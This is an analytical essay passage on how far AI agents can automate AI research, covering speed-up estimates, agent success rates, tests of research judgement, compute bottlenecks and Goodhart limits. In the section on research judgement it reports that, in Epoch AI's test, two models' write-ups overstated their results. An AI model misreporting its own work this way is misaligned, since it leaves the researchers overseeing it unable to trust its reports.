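The result depends heavily on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

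Agents still need a lot of help with longer research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published in November, estimates how often they succeed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

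Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Coding is where AI research overlaps most with what customers buy, but the 25% rate shows that agents can fail at it most of the time.

Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Extending the benchmark trend suggests that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam finds that this is 133 times the task length OpenAI measured internally (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's figure (about 9 minutes).

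Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt forecasts that agents will soon work alone for weeks. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible, while benchmark tasks have known solutions. The comparison doesn't contradict METR's finding, because an agent that succeeds half the time can still speed up research if a researcher can quickly see whether it has succeeded.

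### Tests of research judgement

Coding customers pay least for help with choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests of these skills give mixed results.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested models' research judgement separately from their programming. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

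Beating the best of 24 experts on every task is a demanding standard. But the researchers had already chosen the eight questions, so the test gives little evidence of whether a model would have identified them as worth asking.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested something closer to invention. It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of invention.

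In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, but in this test the agents did well at the work that coding customers pay for and failed at the rest of the research.

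These tests suggest that agents can already choose experiments well when given a clear question, but are much less dependable when they have to invent a method or produce a finding that experts accept. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, so newer models may do better.

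### Closing the loop

Anthropic calls the last stage of automating AI research "closing the loop". In its timeline, agents today run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. At a later date, given only as "20XX?", they could build and train models themselves, with each version of Claude improving the next. Favaro and Clark write that this has not happened and is not inevitable. People still supply the goals, but Claude can match skilled researchers at running an experiment that someone has already specified.

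According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic claims that its business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop by automating AI research. A rival that did so first could release better models sooner and take Anthropic's customers. A prospectus has to warn investors about many ways a company could fail, so this is not a prediction that Anthropic will succeed. But the warning suggests that Anthropic regards coding agents as more than a source of revenue.

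OpenAI has a similar goal and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says that by September 2026 it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in its September report required at least one human intervention, so the system still needs fairly close supervision.

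Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. On that timetable, the labs would need to fund only one or two more generations of models. But the extrapolation assumes that agents will soon acquire the judgement they lacked in the tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis.

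### Would automating researchers mean automating everyone?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI research will be automated before most other work. Their two main points concern how much research is worth and what researchers do.

First, research accounts for less economic growth than people think. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect labs to earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating science.

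The second point is a stronger objection to the fifth premise. Researchers use equipment, coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on track, and Erdil and Barnett think an AI system that could do all of this could do most other jobs too. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. If they are right, AI will have spread through much of the workforce before it can fully replace researchers.

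However, medical science is a poor guide to AI research, because medical scientists prepare tissue samples and handle toxic materials, while AI researchers can do most of an experiment by typing commands. Long projects and teamwork are harder to dismiss as obstacles, since OpenAI's agents fail more often as tasks get longer.

Critics of Erdil and Barnett have also argued that labs have unusual reasons to automate AI research early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so a lab could justify using an expensive agent to do some of their work. The labs know this work better than any other and have their own records of it to train on. Regulation hardly restricts AI research. Mistakes are also easier to accept in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

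These replies make early automation of AI research plausible but don't show that it will happen. They also don't rebut most of the first point, but the narrow-revenue argument doesn't depend on research being AI's most valuable use. A lab could earn nearly all its money from office work and still get its next model sooner because its researchers have better agents.

When GPT-4.5 was a current model, Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that earlier coding tools had automated much of researchers' programming without a dramatic acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence that this has started to change, though a doubled pace is still far from an explosion.

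### Can more researchers make up for limited compute?

A lab with a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers.

A safety measure at OpenAI hints at how scarce this compute is. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after finding early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the compute allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used more compute on other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

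Economists often use the following formula to describe how far one input can replace another:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and L is research effort by people and AI. All three start at 1. The weight on compute is α, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets at one half. The parameter ρ describes how easily research effort replaces compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the pace of progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting value, however much research effort the lab adds.

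| ρ | Pace with 10 times the effort | Pace with 1,000 times the effort | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which gives a maximum of about six times the starting pace. They still expect progress to slow before long, because new ideas get harder to find and each one needs more experiments. The lab would need more chips to sustain progress. AI could help speed up chip production, but only if it spread through the chip industry and probably through its suppliers.

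The labs' experience so far doesn't show which row is right. If OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays were worth 3.1 days of a researcher's work, total effort would have risen about fourfold. Across the table's values of ρ, the formula would then predict a pace 1.6 to 2.0 times the old one. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, but the rows' predictions diverge clearly only when effort grows much more than fourfold.

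Forethought responds that estimates from manufacturing overstate how tightly compute limits AI research. The estimates come from factories where the ratio of labour to machines varied by only about a factor of two, while automation could increase research effort thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. And AI labs can learn from small models, whereas a factory can't learn much about washing machines by building tiny ones.

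Forethought's strongest argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. This has the same effect as increasing K in the formula. The TasteVal result supports a related point, since Claude Opus 5.5 learned as much as the experts from less than half the compute.

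Forethought argues that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments nearly as large as the newest model. This answers a sceptic who might say that only experiments of that size count, and that they get more expensive with every generation.

The choice between these views matters a great deal. One rough estimate uses spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It suggests that effort and compute replace each other easily if all research compute counts equally, but hardly at all if only near-frontier experiments count. The data are patchy and come from four firms, so neither result deserves much confidence.

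Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so compute would limit progress only after research effort had grown a great deal. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software will multiply a lab's effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year, without new hardware. That gain would take eight to ten years at the three- to fourfold yearly software progress that Erdil and Barnett describe. Even by Forethought's estimate, a lab would be unwise to count on automated research to remove its need for more chips.

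### Skills that a lab can't practise by itself

Even with enough compute, a lab that kept its models inside its data centres might improve them only at the things it could test there. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research will not quickly produce an AI system that is good at everything. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people target it, so a system that improved itself against benchmarks might seem to approach superintelligence while getting better mainly at benchmarks.

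Reed argues that code is an exception among kinds of work because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, models have only descriptions and advice to learn from. Reed's example is that Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. There is also no public archive of every step that people took to negotiate a deal or run a large company.

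Reed rejects three possible replies. A model might learn from far fewer examples, but that doesn't help if there are none. A lab might simulate the work, but its researchers would need to know what counts as success, and customers' preferences may not be clear until someone offers them a product. Or a lab might build a model that learns quickly on the job, but Reed doubts that researchers could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on.

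Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar claim about learning from use, but Reed applies it to AI systems that can already do AI research. The claim rests largely on analogies, and Reed warns that some of it is flippant. One piece of evidence is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. If graders are that unreliable for code, which is unusually easy to check, they are probably worse for management or diplomacy.

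The growing use of Codex by non-developers counts partly against Reed's argument, because it suggests that skills learned in programming carry over to other office work. But this growth happened because OpenAI released the product to those users, and their work may have helped OpenAI improve it, so the growth doesn't show that a lab could have reached the same result in private.

A lab could also pay a few hospitals and law firms for data, or run its own business in one field, as Reed suggests. That would be expensive, but it would require much less adoption than the decades-long diffusion in the dependence claim.

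The fifth premise therefore holds best for AI research itself. A lab that sold only to programmers could probably keep improving its coding agents and use them to develop new models faster. People would still have to choose most of the research questions and check the answers, and the lab would need more chips as good ideas became harder to find. Its models might also remain poor at work that nobody outside the lab had let them try.
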